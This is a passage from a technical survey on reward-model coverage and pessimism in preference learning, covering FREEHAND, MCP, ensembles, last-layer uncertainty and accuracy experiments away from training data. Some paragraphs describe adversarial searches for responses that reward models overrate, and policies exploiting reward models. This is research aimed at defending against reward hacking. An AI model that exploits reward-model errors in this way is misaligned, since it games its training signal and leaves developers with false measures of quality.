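A pessimistic algorithm looks for an unfavourable reward that still fits the data, so it may find the functions that ordinary training avoids. Zhan and colleagues describe a version of FREEHAND that does this by gradient steps. It replaces the confidence set with a penalty and works with the objective

L(π, r) = J_r(π) − E_ν[r] − β · (log-likelihood of the labels under r),

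where β sets how closely r must fit the labels. The policy takes steps that raise L and the reward takes steps that lower it. Each reward step needs one response from the current policy, one from the reference distribution and one recorded comparison. It lowers the reward of the policy's response, raises that of the reference response and improves the fit to the comparison. The policy step is an ordinary policy gradient. Zhan and colleagues give no experimental results for this version.

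The same scheme can probe coverage if the policy is held fixed at the target. One starts with a copy r of the fitted reward r̂ and trains it to lower the target policy's value relative to the reference's, while penalizing the mean squared difference between the reward gaps of r and r̂ on data pairs. Repeating the search with different penalty weights traces out an estimate of the error modulus. The penalty requires no preference labels, so the data pairs can include new, unlabelled ones from the same distribution. These help because a large network can match r̂ on every recorded pair and still differ from it on similar pairs.

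Suppose the probe finds a reward that differs from r̂ by 0.1 on data pairs and values the target 2 lower than r̂ does. The worst-case ratio of target difference to data difference is then at least 20, because the class contains a pair of rewards with that ratio. If the search finds a target difference of only 0.2 for the same data difference, the ratio is at least 2 but might be far larger. An imperfect search gives only a lower bound, so a small result does not establish good coverage.

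In the ReLU example, the search can fail depending on where the network starts. If the network already contains the unit relu(x − 1), a gradient step at x = 2 changes the unit's weight without adding a penalty on the data, and the disagreement grows until the search stops. If the unit starts as relu(x), it may have to pass through relu(x − 0.5), which changes rewards on half of the data. The penalty can then turn the search back before it reaches relu(x − 1). The result also depends on r̂, because C measures errors relative to r*, which is unknown.

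Other methods search for responses instead of rewards. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to find responses that one reward model scores highly but on which two models disagree. It labels each of these responses as worse than an ordinary one, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The labels assume that such responses are probably bad, and the retrained model may still have errors that this search misses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also uses disagreement during training, to steer a policy away from responses on which a group of reward models is easy to exploit.

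### Ensembles and last-layer uncertainty

Ensembles can substitute for the probe and require less computation. This approach trains several reward models from different random starts and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to offline preference learning. It generates new trajectories with a learned model of the environment, labels pairs of them with the current reward models, and keeps only pairs whose labels have high confidence and low variance.

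Each member of an ensemble is a typical result of training, so the spread among members can be much smaller than the worst case. If every member starts with zero weight on relu(x − 1), that weight stays at zero, and the ensemble shows no disagreement about a change beyond x = 1. Filtering can then make matters worse by letting confident errors that the members share into the training data. Disagreement may also reflect something other than poor coverage. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the responses on which models disagree may be longer or more likely to be cut off.

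Another substitute is last-layer uncertainty, which applies the linear formula to a response's last-layer features, as D² does for linear rewards. It misses any error that a change in the earlier layers would cause. Kang and colleagues also observed that unfamiliar inputs can have small features, which may lower a response's uncertainty score when it should rise. In their networks, the features of unfamiliar inputs also lay further outside the directions that the next layer used, which could raise the score, so the net effect is hard to predict.

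### Accuracy away from the training data

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimised policy's distribution. Most experiments measure a similar quantity, how often a reward model ranks new pairs correctly.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with one to eight billion parameters, using three random seeds and updating all the weights. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, and another on the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. They tested the chat-trained models on new chat responses, on the same responses after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish, and on pairs from mathematics and code. For the mathematics-trained models, they used a different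 set of mathematics problems to test a change of wording, and chat and code to test new subjects.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
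| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model trained on mathematics was right about 97% of the time on held-out pairs from the training distribution but no better than chance on new subjects, so high accuracy on the held-out pairs did not predict the failure. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the wording changed, as the single-token theorem suggests, but those trained on chat data did better on new subjects. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

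A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. Four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each response. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The explicit models' result was predictable from the last-layer features. For instruction-tuned models, the widest-margin separator of the training pairs in those features also ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

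*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Good features can nearly eliminate the loss of accuracy from new wording. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) builds a robot reward model on pre-trained vision features, and rephrasing its instructions lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.002.

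Accuracy is an imperfect proxy for coverage. It depends only on which response a model ranks higher, so a reward gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 10. It is also measured on the one reward function that training produced, whereas C is determined by the worst case in the class. A trained model can therefore be accurate on new responses even when C is infinite, if it happens to extrapolate well to them.

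### Conservative methods in practice

Wang and Zhou combine the search for an unfavourable reward with policy training. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), first fits a reward r̂ and a model of the environment. It then repeats two steps:

1. Choose a reward and an environment model that make the current policy look poor relative to a reference, with penalties for departing from the fitted versions on the data.
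2. Raise the probability of actions that lead to high reward under the chosen models.

The reward penalty is λ₁ times the average absolute difference between the reward gaps of r and r̂ on recorded pairs.

The guarantee allows general reward classes and uses a coefficient like C, but with average absolute errors on both the target and the data. When both coefficients are computed on the same pairs, this one is never smaller than C, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel on the target and the average absolute error on the data cannot exceed the root-mean-square error. In the running example it is 3 instead of 2. The loss due to reward errors falls as 1/√N, as in FREEHAND.

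MCP avoids an explicit confidence set, but its theorem sets λ₁ in proportion to the coefficient, which the user does not know. The theorem also assumes that step 1 finds the exact minimum, which gradient search over a neural network may miss. The bound contains a term for errors in the environment model under every policy that the algorithm visits, so covering the target policy alone may not be enough. If the reward network can add units like relu(x − 1), the coefficient can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

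Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 preferences and three random seeds. They took the baseline results from earlier papers. The next table compares MCP with MR, which fits an ordinary reward network, and APPO, an earlier conservative method by Kang and Oh. Ranks are out of six methods, and success rates are averages of the published task results.

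| Measure | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.88 | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| Mean success, 500 preferences | 49.2% | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| Mean success, 1,000 preferences | 50.8% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

MCP has the best average rank, but APPO has the higher mean success rate at both sizes. Results differ greatly between tasks. With 1,000 preferences, MCP succeeded 69.7% of the time at pressing a button beyond a wall, compared with 0.5% for MR. At a sweeping task, MCP succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 87.5% for MR.

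The tests of MCP's components give limited evidence for pessimism itself. Setting λ₁ to zero almost stopped learning on one task, but it also stops the preference data from constraining the chosen reward, so failure is to be expected. Raising λ₁ is more informative, because it moves the chosen reward towards r̂ and makes the method less pessimistic. When λ₁ rose from its best value to 10, success fell from 99.1% to 86.3% on opening a drawer and from 34.1% to 19.9% on sweeping an object into a hole. These drops are at most suggestive, given three seeds and standard deviations of 8 to 10 points at λ₁ = 10.

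For language models, *Sail into the Headwind* gives a simple reason to be conservative. In a problem with three possible responses, one comparison that happens to favour a poor, rarely seen response can mislead DPO and several of its variants. The resulting loss exceeds 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with probability at least about 10%, even when more than half of the data show the best response. The paper's practical method combines its pessimistic objective with a rule that gradually changes untrustworthy labels. Its largest gains over DPO on two chat-quality benchmarks were 13.0 points (AlpacaEval 2.0) and 11.5 points (Arena-Hard). These gains are for the full method, so they do not measure the separate contributions of pessimism and better coverage.

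The main results of all these experiments are accuracies, success rates or benchmark scores, not measured class-dependent coefficients. Measuring the coefficient for frozen features would require only the matrix calculation above. For a fully trained network, the probe would give a lower bound on the coefficient.

A high win rate can reveal poor density-ratio coverage. A lemma in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) limits how much two policies can overlap if one usually beats the other. If the target policy's responses win 99% of comparisons against the data policy's, the lemma implies that some response is at least 7.5 times as likely under the target policy as under the data policy. This bound holds for every reward class, so a high win rate cannot show whether a particular reward model's features or architecture make up for responses underrepresented in the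 data.
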